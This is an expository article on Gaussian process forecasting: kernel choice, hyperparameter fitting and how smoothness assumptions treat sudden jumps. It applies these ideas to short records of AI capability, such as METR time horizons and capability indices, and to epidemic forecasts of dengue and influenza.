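# Gaussian process forecasting and sudden jumps in AI capability

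## What is a Gaussian process, and what would it forecast about AI?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use it to estimate a whole curve from a few measurements and to quantify their uncertainty about the parts they have not measured. They assume that the curve takes similar values at nearby points. The method is named after the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, and is called kriging in geostatistics. Epidemiologists have applied it to influenza and COVID-19, where forecasters may have only a few weeks of case counts. Records of AI capability are also short, so the method is a natural candidate for forecasting them. But some of the AI futures that people worry about most are sudden, and a model based on the assumption that nearby values are similar seems poorly suited to predicting them.

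### A distribution over curves

The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter "Regression"), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, "any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian ...". In forecasting, each variable is the height of the curve at one moment. The heights at any five dates, for example, follow a five-dimensional normal distribution.

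A mean function and a kernel determine the whole distribution. The mean function m(t) is the expected height at time t before seeing any data. The kernel k(a,b) is the covariance between the heights at times a and b, so it determines how much an observation at one date changes the forecast for another.

Drawing samples makes the phrase "distribution over curves" more concrete. To draw one curve, a computer calculates the covariance for every pair of dates on a fine grid, draws one set of heights from the resulting normal distribution, and joins the dots. A few thousand draws give a fair picture of which shapes are likely under the prior, the model's distribution over curves before accounting for the data. Discarding every curve that misses the observations leaves samples from the posterior, the distribution after accounting for the data. Nobody computes the posterior this way, because nearly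 all the curves would be discarded, but the algebra below gives the same answer exactly.

She, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread*, fitted a Gaussian process to British COVID-19 data with the most common kernel, the squared exponential:

k(a,b) = α² exp(−(a−b)²/2β²)

Here α sets the vertical scale. At any one date the curve has standard deviation α around the mean function, so a large α allows wide excursions. The length-scale β sets the horizontal scale. Two dates one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.607; at two length-scales it has dropped to 0.135, and at three to 0.011, which is close to nothing. A long β therefore produces slow, stately curves and a short β produces wiggly ones. Either way the curves are smooth in a strict sense, with no breaks and no corners. (Other kernels give rougher curves.)

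Measurements also contain error. Each observation y is usually assumed to equal the true height plus independent normal noise with variance σ². She and colleagues' general formula gives each observation its own noise variance, which is useful when some measurements are much less reliable than others.

### From observations to a forecast

Suppose there are n observations, at times t₁ to tₙ, and the aim is to forecast the height at some other time s. Write K for the n-by-n table of covariances between the observation times, and c for the list of n covariances between s and each of them. The posterior at s is a normal distribution with

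mean = m(s) + cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = α² − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

In the first line, y − m lists the surprises, meaning how far each observation fell above or below the mean function. The term σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, so noisier data count for less. The inverse (K + σ²I)⁻¹ corrects for overlap, since two observations a day apart provide little more information than one. Multiplying by c gives the most weight to the observations most strongly correlated with s. The forecast is the prior expectation plus a weighted sum of past surprises.

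The second line starts from α², the variance before any data, and subtracts the reduction due to the observations. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the resulting variance depends only on when the measurements were made, not on the observed values y. With the parameters fixed, a shocking result therefore gives error bars of the same width as an unsurprising one on the same date.

One case is small enough to do by hand. Let α = β = 1, with a mean function of zero and no noise, and take a single observation, y = 1 at t = 0. The table K shrinks to the number 1. For a forecast at t = 1, c is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The forecast mean is 0.607 × 1 = 0.607, and the variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632. Other dates follow in the same way:

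| Forecast time | Mean | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 | −0.95 to 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 | −1.81 to 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.000 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The forecast is nearly certain close to the observation. Three length-scales away, it is practically the same as the prior. Noise further reduces the observation's influence. With a noise variance of σ² = 0.25, the forecast at t = 1 has a mean of 0.485 and a variance of 0.706.

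The table also shows how much the forecast depends on the mean function. A rising straight line is a more sensible mean for a measure of AI capability that has risen for years than the zero that textbooks usually use for convenience, because a zero mean would make the forecast sink back to zero. With the rising line, the 1 in the example stands for a model that scored one unit above the trend, and the forecast gradually returns to the trend line.

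### Choosing the parameters

The example took α and β as known. In practice the forecaster has to get them from somewhere, and by far the most common way is to pick the values that make the observed data most probable, averaging over all the curves the model allows. That probability is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½(y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

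Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the first term as a measure of fit and the second as a penalty on complexity. A short length-scale lets the curve pass through every point but makes the penalty large, because a model that could have produced almost any data assigns little probability to any particular data set. Rasmussen describes this as an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting.

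That is a fair description when there is plenty of data, but not when there is very little. With one observation, the marginal likelihood does not depend on β, because a single point carries no information about smoothness. The forecast still does. In the example above, changing β from 1 to 3 would have moved the forecast at t = 1 from 0.607 to 0.946 and cut the variance from 0.632 to 0.105. If a second, noiseless observation is added at t = 1, also equal to 1, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as β grows, without limit. The fitted length-scale is then infinite, and the forecast from just two points is a flat line at 1 with no uncertainty at any time. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) proves more generally that whenever noiseless data differ from the prior mean by a constant, the fitted length-scale is infinite and no predictive uncertainty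 remains.

Real scores are noisy, so that exact case won't arise, but milder versions are common. One problem is that the same variation in the data can be explained as noise or as wiggles in the underlying curve. In a demonstration, Rasmussen and Williams took data from a process with length-scale 1 and noise of 0.1 (as a standard deviation) and deliberately refitted them with the wrong length-scale. At a length-scale of 0.3, the fit put the noise at 0.00005 and treated every bump as real, while at 3 it put the noise at 0.89 and treated nearly every bump as error. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true values in this case, but on sparser data it may have several peaks. *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, by Williams, illustrates this with two quite different curves through the same points.

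The peak that the search finds can then depend on chance. The tutorial *Optimizing Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters* fitted one sparse data set twice, changing only the random starting point of the search. The first run gave a noise level of 0.20 and the second 1.82, and both overfitted. Adding a penalty against short length-scales made the answer stable, but the model then underfitted, with α at about 0.0005 and a curve too rigid to follow the data.

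*Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series* (2012) simulated series of realistic length, 5 to 15 equally spaced points, and found that practically every fit to the shortest ones chose too short a length-scale. Bounding the length-scale and the noise improved the fits a great deal. Fits can also choose too long a length-scale, which is more dangerous for forecasting. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) notes that short and long length-scales can both explain a small dataset, so the true length-scale may be shorter than the fitted one. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a cosmology paper, shows in a four-point example that when the length-scale is too long, the stated uncertainty stays very small even far from the data.

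For a forecaster worried about sudden change, setting the length-scale too short is a very different mistake from setting it too long. If it is too short, the forecast soon returns to the trend line and its error bars widen to their full prior width. A length-scale that is too long makes the error bars too narrow, which gives the forecaster a false sense of security. A handful of data points is often not enough to show which length-scale is right, so the choice depends on what the forecaster already believed about the pace of change. Averaging over many plausible values of β reflects this uncertainty better than picking one, though the average still depends on that prior belief.

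### The series to be forecast

The best-known record of AI capability over time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the AI has a 50% chance of completing it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They ran each AI model on every task about eight times and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI can work unattended.

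Forecasters first take the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's, six years later, was 110 minutes, so on an ordinary scale all but the last few models would lie flat along the bottom. On a log scale, a constant doubling time is a straight line. The log also suits a Gaussian process, which treats errors above and below the curve symmetrically.

Measurement error varies along this series. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. So the latest points, which matter most to a forecast, may also be among the noisiest.

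The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The method gives each AI model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, both on the same scale. The predicted score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. A computer finds the numbers that best fit the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks.

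The fit does not use release dates, so if the index rises smoothly over the years, the method did not impose that smoothness. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and at the index's launch 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so a new benchmark can shift the scores of old models, which makes the past observations in any curve fit slightly provisional.

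The AI developer Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The statistical method is the same, but the data include hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Few tests and models connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI numbers cannot be compared directly with ECI numbers. Anthropic's trend line includes only models that advanced its own frontier. The line up to Claude Opus 4.6 has eight points, according to a later Anthropic statement quoted in a discussion of *over eight months of progress in two*. That is a short series by the standards of the simulations above. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on the AECI trajectory.

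### Three things called "sudden"

People who say that AI might improve suddenly can mean quite different events, and the differences matter to a forecaster.

A level jump is a one-off rise in the series, whatever its slope afterwards. If the time horizon went from 2 hours to 8 with a single release and then kept doubling at the old pace, that would be a level jump of two doublings. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a break in the level. For example, the doubling time might fall from eight months to four. A changepoint is the date at which the process behind a series changes in either way.

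A one-time jump in level and a lasting increase in the rate of progress are easy to distinguish in theory, but hard to distinguish from the latest data point. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year and a new model comes out every six months, so each model normally gains 5 points on the last. The newest model gains 10. The level may have jumped by 5 points, or progress may have doubled to 20 points a year. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and their predictions differ only from the next model onward. Anthropic's test for acceleration fits one straight line to the earlier part of the AECI trend and another to the later part, then divides the second slope by the first. In this example, it could return a ratio of 2 under either explanation.

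Growth could also keep speeding up without any changepoint. Each year's gain would then exceed the previous year's, measured in ECI points or on a log scale, since steady doubling already looks explosive when plotted in hours. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a mechanism that might produce this, in which higher ECI scores mean more AI labour for research, which increases total research effort and raises ECI scores again. He thinks the open question is whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate over time even with computing power held fixed, and considers that outcome "far from inevitable". METR compared an ever-steepening (hyperbolic) curve with plain exponential growth, and the exponential fitted much better, but the comparison only covered models released by March 2025.

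This is relevant to what AI researchers call takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A takeoff is discontinuous if it breaks from the earlier trend. It could also be fast but continuous, if a feedback loop compressed years of ordinary progress into a few months along an unbroken curve. Would a Gaussian process fitted to these short records fail to forecast either kind of takeoff, and if so, can the model be fixed?

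## What does assuming smoothness say about a sudden jump?

A Gaussian process gives every rise some probability, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. How small that probability is for a sudden jump depends mostly on the kernel. The squared exponential makes jumps less likely than any other common kernel, and some alternatives make them far more likely. None of them produces a true break in the curve, which is due as much to the normal distribution as to the smoothness assumption.

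### How rough the curves can be

Take the change in the curve over a short gap r. Its variance is

2α²(1 − ρ(r))

where ρ(r) is the correlation between two heights that far apart. (Bingham and Symons (2018), in *Gaussian random fields on the sphere and sphere cross line*, call this the incremental variance.) A kernel allows sudden movement if ρ drops quickly as the gap opens. Under the squared exponential, 1 − ρ is about r²/2β² for small gaps. Under Matérn 1/2, the roughest kernel in common use, it is about r/β. The square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so a squared exponential curve hardly moves over a short gap and a Matérn 1/2 curve moves a good deal.

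Matérn 1/2 belongs to a family of kernels with an extra parameter for smoothness. Rasmussen and Williams give the three most useful members, written here with α and β as before:

- Matérn 1/2: α² exp(−r/β)
- Matérn 3/2: α² (1 + √3r/β) exp(−√3r/β)
- Matérn 5/2: α² (1 + √5r/β + 5r²/3β²) exp(−√5r/β)

*Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel* (Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how smooth the resulting curves are. A Matérn 5/2 curve can be differentiated only twice, so its slope and curvature both vary without breaks. A Matérn 3/2 curve can be differentiated only once, so it has a slope everywhere, but that slope is jagged. A Matérn 1/2 curve is continuous but has no slope, and is as rough as Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. As the smoothness parameter grows without limit, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared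 exponential, whose curves have derivatives of every order.

The two extremes differ most visibly in how often a curve crosses its mean. A squared exponential curve crosses upwards once every 2πβ on average, or about every 6.3 years if the length-scale β is one year. Once a Matérn 1/2 curve touches its mean, it crosses it infinitely many times in any interval that starts at that moment, however short.

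The data are unlikely to show which of these pictures of AI progress is right. Rasmussen and Williams doubt that a finite, noisy data set can distinguish the smoother Matérn kernels from the squared exponential, and a capability record with eight points is very small. They also report the statistician Michael Stein's objection that the squared exponential is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes, and his advice to use the Matérn family instead. Da Costa and colleagues, who had differential equations in mind, recommend curves as irregular as the problem permits, because unneeded smoothness leads to overconfidence.

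### Continuous or hopeless

No stationary kernel produces curves that run smoothly for years and occasionally jump. A kernel is stationary if the correlation depends only on the gap between two dates, as it does for the squared exponential and the Matérn family. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured, and Yu. K. Belyaev proved in 1961, that the curves of a stationary Gaussian process are either continuous or unbounded on every interval, however short. A curve with a few isolated jumps is neither, because it is discontinuous at the jumps but bounded between them.

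As the window around a date narrows, the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in it shrinks to zero if the curve is continuous there, or to the size of the jump if it isn't. Bingham and Symons note that for a Gaussian process this limit is not random, which helps explain the result. Practically every draw has the same limit at a given date, and in a stationary process the limit is also the same at every date. A curve that jumps in March 2027 and is calm for the rest of the decade would violate both conditions. Belyaev's theorem further restricts the limit for a stationary process to zero or infinity.

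Dropping stationarity allows a Gaussian process to jump, but only in a limited way. *Theory of approximation and continuity of random processes* (2013) gives the example of a curve that equals −ε before time zero and +ε afterwards, where ε is a normally distributed random number. This is a Gaussian process, and it always jumps at time zero. A forecaster can write a break at a chosen date into the kernel, which is the idea behind changepoint kernels. But spreading the probability over many possible dates gives a mixture of Gaussian processes, which is no longer Gaussian.

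The distinction between a jump and a steep climb matters less in practice than in theory. AI capability is observed only when new models arrive, every few weeks or months, and a jump between two readings looks the same as a steep climb. For forecasting, the important quantity is the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to a large difference between consecutive readings.

### The odds of a big rise in two months

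Suppose the series is the logarithm of METR's time horizon with the trend removed, measured in units of two doublings. A one-unit rise then takes a horizon from 2 hours to 8, on top of any change from the trend. With α = 1 and β = 1 year, how likely is a rise of at least one unit over a given two months?

Two months is a sixth of a year. Under the squared exponential, the correlation across that gap is exp(−1/72) = 0.9862, so the variance of the change is 2 × 0.0138 = 0.0276 and its standard deviation is 0.166. A one-unit rise is a 6.0 standard deviation event. Under Matérn 1/2 the correlation is exp(−1/6) = 0.8465, the standard deviation is 0.554, and the same rise is a 1.8 standard deviation event. The other kernels fall between these two:

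| Kernel | Derivatives | SD of two-month change | One-unit rise, in SDs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | all orders | 0.166 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Matérn 5/2 | two | 0.212 | 4.7 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Matérn 3/2 | one | 0.262 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Brownian motion (variance 1 per year) | none | 0.408 | 2.4 | 1 in 140 |
| Matérn 1/2 | none | 0.554 | 1.8 | 1 in 28 |

Four of these five rows use the same α and β and differ only in the assumed smoothness, which the data can barely determine. A decade contains 60 two-month gaps. Under Matérn 1/2, a forecaster should expect about two of them to contain a one-unit rise. Under the squared exponential, the chance of seeing one in any record that people will actually keep is negligible. Seeing one in the lifetime of the universe so far would not be astonishing, but only because that period contains about 80 billion two-month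 gaps.

The seemingly high figure for Matérn 1/2 is not really the probability of a jump, because the curve jitters constantly, falls as often as it rises, and reaches a one-unit rise through many small movements. The change over a single day has a standard deviation of 0.074, so a one-unit rise overnight is a 13.5 standard deviation event. Under the squared exponential, it would be a 365 standard deviation event.

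These models accommodate changes in slope much more easily than jumps in level. Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to three within two months, which adds one unit a year to the slope. Under Matérn 3/2, the slope typically changes by 1.67 units a year over that time, so this change is only 0.6 standard deviations. Under the squared exponential, it is 3.5. A forecaster who worries mainly about faster progress could therefore reasonably use Matérn 3/2, under which the odds of a level jump are still only 1 in 14,000.

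All these odds are calculated without any data, and data can make a smooth kernel's forecasts even narrower. Under the squared exponential kernel, two noiseless readings two months apart give the level of the curve and, in effect, its slope. The standard deviation of the forecast for two months after the second reading drops to 0.038, so a value one unit from the forecast would be 26 standard deviations away. Under Matérn 1/2, the earlier reading adds no information once the latest one is known, and the standard deviation is 0.532.

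A shorter length-scale makes large rises less surprising. With β cut from one year to two months, the squared exponential gives a one-unit rise in two months a 13% chance. But half a year ahead is then three length-scales away, so the forecaster loses most of the ability to predict that far ahead.

Measurement error also makes a jump in the readings less surprising, because the model can attribute much of the jump to error. Suppose each reading has an error with standard deviation 0.2. The variance of the measured change rises from 0.028 to 0.108, and a one-unit rise becomes a 3.0 standard deviation event, with odds of about 1 in 900. If that rise occurs, the squared exponential model attributes 74% of it to error and only 26% to real progress. A forecaster who uses this model would tend to dismiss the first sign of a jump as a bad measurement.

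### The same kernel, with and without jumps

The kernel alone does not rule out sudden jumps, because a process that changes only by jumping can have exactly the same kernel as one that never jumps.

The random telegraph signal, which engineers use to model bursts of electrical noise, switches back and forth between two values at random moments. Let the values be +1 and −1, and let it switch once every two years on average. The correlation between its values at two dates is then exp(−r), with r in years. That is Matérn 1/2 with α = 1 and β = 1 year. The two processes have the same mean, the same variance and the same correlation at every gap, but they behave quite differently:

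| | Matérn 1/2 Gaussian process | Telegraph signal |
|---|---|---|
| SD of two-month change | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Chance of ending two months exactly where it began | 0% | 92.3% |
| Chance of a rise of at least 1 in two months | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Chance of a rise of at least 2 in two months | 0.015% | 3.8% |
| Chance of a rise of at least 2 in one day | practically 0 | 0.07% |

The best linear forecast, meaning the best weighted sum of past readings, depends only on means and correlations, so it is the same for both. After a reading of +1, the forecast for two months later is 0.846, with an error variance of 0.283. The telegraph signal can never equal 0.846, which is the average of +1 and −1 weighted by their probabilities of 92.3% and 7.7%.

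The Gaussian 95% interval around this forecast runs from −0.20 to 1.89. It contains the later value whenever the signal is still at +1, so its coverage, the share of later observations that fall inside the interval, is 92.3%. Every miss would be a switch, which is the only kind of change in this series, but a forecaster who checked only the coverage would think the model was nearly right.

A process that jumps can also have the same kernel as Brownian motion. One example is the compound Poisson process, which stays flat between jumps of random size at random times. Unser and Tafti (2011), in *Stochastic Models for Sparse and Piecewise-Smooth Signals*, point out that one cannot tell the two apart from covariances alone. Suppose jumps of +2 or −2, equally likely, arrive once every four years on average. The variance then grows by 1 a year, as it does for the Brownian motion in the table of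 kernels. Yet the chance of a rise of at least 2 in two months is 2.0% for the Poisson process and about 1 in 2 million for Brownian motion, a ratio of roughly 40,000.

Unser and Tafti also tested how much accuracy a linear method loses by ignoring the difference. They took one signal of each kind, added noise, and tried to recover the original with three methods, each tuned as well as possible. The best linear method was the most accurate on Brownian motion. On the jumping signal, it was less accurate at every noise level than a method that penalises total up-and-down movement and so favours flat stretches with sharp steps. Linear methods smear a sharp step across the neighbouring points. The test used data on both sides of each jump, and forecasting is harder because it has data on only one side.

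The correlations of a process and its tendency to jump are separate choices. Unser, Tafti and Sun (2011), in *A unified formulation of Gaussian vs. sparse stochastic processes*, build a process by feeding random shocks through a fixed filter. In the simplest case, each new value is a constant times the previous value plus a fresh shock. The filter determines the correlations, provided the shocks have a finite variance, and the distribution of the shocks determines whether the path moves gradually or jumps. Normal shocks give the most gradual movement. In the second part of the work, of the same title (2011), summing the shocks a second time turns the jumping path into connected straight lines with sudden changes in slope, while the Gaussian version becomes a smooth curve.

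A short record may contain no jumps even if the process produces them. If jumps occur once every four years on average, a three-year record has none 47% of the time. A forecaster with such a record would need other evidence to justify using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

### After the surprise

After a sudden jump, the next forecast should presumably be less certain than the last one. But the jump doesn't make a Gaussian process with fixed parameters less certain, because its predictive variance doesn't depend on the observed values. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call this a "somewhat disappointing feature" and propose a heavy-tailed process without it.

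The example with two noiseless readings shows how badly a smoothness assumption can handle a jump. If both readings are 0, the squared exponential forecast for two months later is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.038. If the readings are 0 and then 1, a rise of 6.0 standard deviations, the forecast is 1.95 and its standard deviation is still only 0.038. The model extrapolates the rise as a steep slope and predicts almost as large a rise again. If the rise was really a one-time jump to a new level and the next reading is also 1, the forecast will miss by about 25 standard deviations. Under Matérn 1/2, the forecast after the same two readings is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.532, so a third reading of 1 would be well within one standard deviation.

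Noise makes this result considerably weaker. With an error of 0.2 in each reading, the squared exponential forecast is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.25, because the model now treats most of the rise as error. With or without noise, the interval is as wide as it would have been if there had been no jump.

If forecasters refit the parameters after each reading, a surprise does change the forecast's uncertainty. In the noiseless example, keeping β at one year and choosing the α that makes the two readings most probable raises α from 1 to 4.3. The standard deviation of the forecast rises in proportion, from 0.038 to 0.16, but the forecast itself remains at 1.95 because, without noise, α cancels out of the mean. Since the model uses a single α for all dates, refitting also widens its intervals at every date, including long stretches of the past in which nothing unusual happened.

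### Forecasting decline on a rising series

The forecast's return to the prior mean is harmless for a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, but it gives absurd results for one that keeps rising.

If a series stood at 1 a year ago and stands at 2 today, a straight line through the two readings gives 3, 4 and 5 for the next three years. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, a mean of zero, β = 1 year and no noise gives 1.29, 0.29 and 0.02. This forecast falls rapidly only because the mean was set to zero, and a series that records the best AI model so far cannot fall at all.

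The straight-line mean from the last section is the simplest remedy. But if the line is fixed, the error bars never grow past the limit set by α, as if the forecaster knew the future trend exactly.

A linear kernel removes this false certainty. Its simplest form is σ₀² + ab for two dates a and b, which Rasmussen and Williams derive from ordinary straight-line regression with normal priors on the intercept and slope. The sum of two kernels is also a kernel, so a forecaster can add a linear kernel to a squared exponential or Matérn kernel to get a trend of uncertain slope with wiggles around it. The chapter *Regression* notes that a linear model's uncertainty grows with distance. For instance, if the slope is uncertain by 0.3 units a year, this adds 0.9 units of uncertainty three years out.

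Both remedies still assume a single permanent trend line. After a level jump, the model forecasts a drift back to the old line, so it treats any breakthrough as temporary. On a rising series, this doesn't require a fall, because the frontier could stall while the trend catches up. The model also forecasts a return to the old line after a slope change, until enough new readings have accumulated to tilt the line.

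Random walks avoid this because they have no line to return to. In a random walk with drift, the forecast starts from the latest level and continues at the average pace, so a level jump stays in the forecast permanently. In an integrated random walk, the slope follows a random walk, and the forecast continues at the latest slope. The model's curves can be differentiated once, according to Da Costa and colleagues' results, and its error bars widen quickly. If the variance of the slope grows by 1 a year, and the current level and slope are known exactly, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.58 after one year and 3.0 after three.

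An integrated random walk is therefore a sensible choice for a series whose pace may change. But its standard deviation over two months is only 0.039, so a one-unit jump in level is 25 standard deviations, even less likely than under the squared exponential before any data. Adding an ordinary random walk with a variance of 1 a year reduces the jump to 2.4 standard deviations. The combined model lets both the level and the pace change randomly and does not predict a decline. It is probably the best of the simple options for a rising series, although its curves still have no jumps.

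### Can't a Gaussian process fit anything?

People who know Gaussian processes from machine learning may correctly object that these models can fit any continuous function, however steep. The usual version of the theorem, given in the lecture slides *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes*, is that a weighted sum of copies of the squared exponential kernel can come as close as one wishes to any continuous function on a bounded, closed region.

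The theorem is about what the model can represent. With accurate readings packed closely enough on both sides of a steep rise, the posterior will follow the rise. But infinitely many curves pass through the readings up to today and diverge afterwards, and the model can represent all of them about equally well. The kernel and the mean function, not the theorem, determine which of them are likely. This is why *The Kernel Cookbook* attributes almost all of a Gaussian process's ability to generalise to the choice of kernel.

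The earlier example shows how different the two tasks are. Given noiseless readings of 0 and then 1, two months apart, the squared exponential model estimates a value of 0.50 halfway between them, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the fitted curve passes through both points. Before the second reading, the same model gave a rise that large a probability of about one in a billion.

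## How well do Gaussian processes forecast epidemics from few observations?

Gaussian processes can forecast epidemics well a few weeks ahead, and much further ahead if the disease follows the seasons closely. But the successful forecasts rarely came from few observations in total, because forecasters usually had years of data on earlier seasons as well as a few readings from the current one.

### Why epidemiologists use them

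Health officials need forecasts early in an outbreak, when there are few case reports. The reports also arrive late. *Temporally-Reweighted Chinese Restaurant Process Mixtures* (2017) assumes that a forecaster of flu in the United States knows its level only up to two weeks ago. Many infections never enter the records. Li and Gu (2021), in *Robust estimation of SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in US counties*, cite antibody tests suggesting that about 30 million Americans had caught COVID-19 by July 2020, when laboratories had confirmed fewer than 5 million cases.

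A Gaussian process handles such data fairly naturally. Its forecasting formulas don't require evenly spaced readings, so it can still forecast when a week is missing, and they can account for some reports being less reliable than others.

The main alternative is a compartmental model, which divides the population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and uses equations to describe how people move between them. The equations need a transmission rate, which nobody observes directly. Xu, Kypraios and O'Neill (2016), in *Bayesian non-parametric inference for stochastic epidemic models using Gaussian Processes*, point out that modellers often treat this rate as constant, although it can change when people become more cautious or governments intervene. Senanayake, O'Callaghan and Ramos (2016), in *Predicting Spatio–Temporal Propagation of Seasonal Influenza Using Variational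 Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that the main drivers of influenza are still poorly understood, so they are wary of models with a fixed functional form.

Epidemiologists also use Gaussian processes to approximate slow computer simulations. In *Gaussian process emulation for exploring complex infectious disease models*, Langmüller, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulation, loosely inspired by dengue, that tracks every individual in a population. Such an approximation can match the simulation closely even if the simulation is a poor guide to real epidemics, so its accuracy is not evidence about how well Gaussian processes forecast epidemics.

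### Matching the current season to past ones

The most demanding comparison with other methods was a contest that several US government agencies launched in 2015. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules and results. For training, sixteen teams received weekly counts of confirmed dengue cases from 19 seasons in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and 9 in Iquitos, Peru. They then forecast four later seasons, making a new forecast every four weeks.

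Teams forecast the week in which cases would peak, the number of cases in that week, and the total for the season. For each target, a team divided its probability among a set of possible ranges, and its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct range. Spreading the probability evenly scores −3.95 over the 52 possible peak weeks and −2.40 over the 11 ranges for case numbers. A forecast that scores lower than the even spread for the same target is worse than a guess made with no information.

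One team, VectorBiTE, built its entry around a Gaussian process. It used only case counts and tried to identify, as each season unfolded, which past seasons were most similar. For example, suppose that every season has an unobserved severity, and that the kernel depends on severity as well as on the week. Two severe seasons are then strongly correlated. After twelve weeks of unusually high counts, the model infers that the current season is probably severe, and the later weeks of past severe seasons determine most of the forecast. If the model were given only the current season's curve, its forecasts would soon return to the prior mean. *When in Doubt* applies a related idea to influenza, using a neural network to learn how similar the current season is to earlier ones.

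VectorBiTE also transformed the counts and used a heteroskedastic model, in which the noise can vary over the season. It then simulated many possible courses for the rest of the season. If 12% of the simulated curves peak in week 30, the forecast gives that week a 12% chance of being the highest. Separate forecasts for each week don't give this probability because it depends on how the counts in different weeks vary together, which a Gaussian process specifies.

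Over the first 24 weeks of the season, VectorBiTE apparently forecast San Juan's peak week better than all fifteen other teams. This is a respectable result, but the Gaussian process may not explain all of it, because Johansson and colleagues cite the team's method among the ensemble approaches, which combine several models. The organisers' baseline also forecast peak week better overall than any team. It was a conventional time-series model that combined seasonal patterns with short-term correlation, and it had only four parameters for Iquitos and five for San Juan.

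Every individual model in the contest, including the Gaussian process, did no better on at least one target than a guess that gave every outcome equal probability. Only a plain average of all the forecasts beat that guess on every target. Scores rose by about 0.043 a week as the season went on. They were lower in seasons with high peaks, the seasons health officials most need to know about.

Entries with a mechanistic component, such as a compartmental model of disease transmission, scored on average 0.65 lower on a logarithmic scale than purely statistical ones, which means they gave the actual outcome roughly half as much probability. Johansson and colleagues suggest that standard statistical software makes it easier to get the uncertainty right. All these scores may be somewhat higher than they would have been in real time, because the teams worked with final counts from past seasons and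 did not have to deal with reporting delays.

### Putting the calendar into the kernel

Influenza forecasters have a more direct way to use earlier seasons, which is to write the calendar into the kernel. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of eight weeks, two readings a year apart have a correlation of less than one in a billion. Last winter would then provide practically no information about this one. A periodic kernel solves this problem. With time in years, it is

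k(a,b) = α² exp(−2 sin²(π(a−b))/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls within a year. If ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.37 after three months and 0.14 after six, then climbs back to exactly 1 after twelve.

A correlation of exactly 1 is too strong, because it makes every year identical. Senanayake and colleagues found that a periodic kernel alone produced the same peak every winter. Xu and colleagues used a similar kernel to estimate the infection rate of measles in London from 1948 to 1957, and their estimates differed from year to year by only about 10⁻¹¹, compared with infection rates of around 5 × 10⁻⁷. The kernel forces the years to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that measles behaved the same way every year.

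The usual remedy is to add other kernels. Senanayake and colleagues added a squared exponential with a long length-scale, for slow changes over many years, and a third kernel whose length-scale varies between summer and winter, so that the curve can move quickly when flu is spreading and slowly when it isn't. On the national record from 1972 to 2006, the mean squared error of the fit fell from 0.055 with the periodic kernel alone to 0.043 with the slow one added, and to 0.017 with all three. These errors measure how closely the model reproduced the record, which is much easier than forecasting it.

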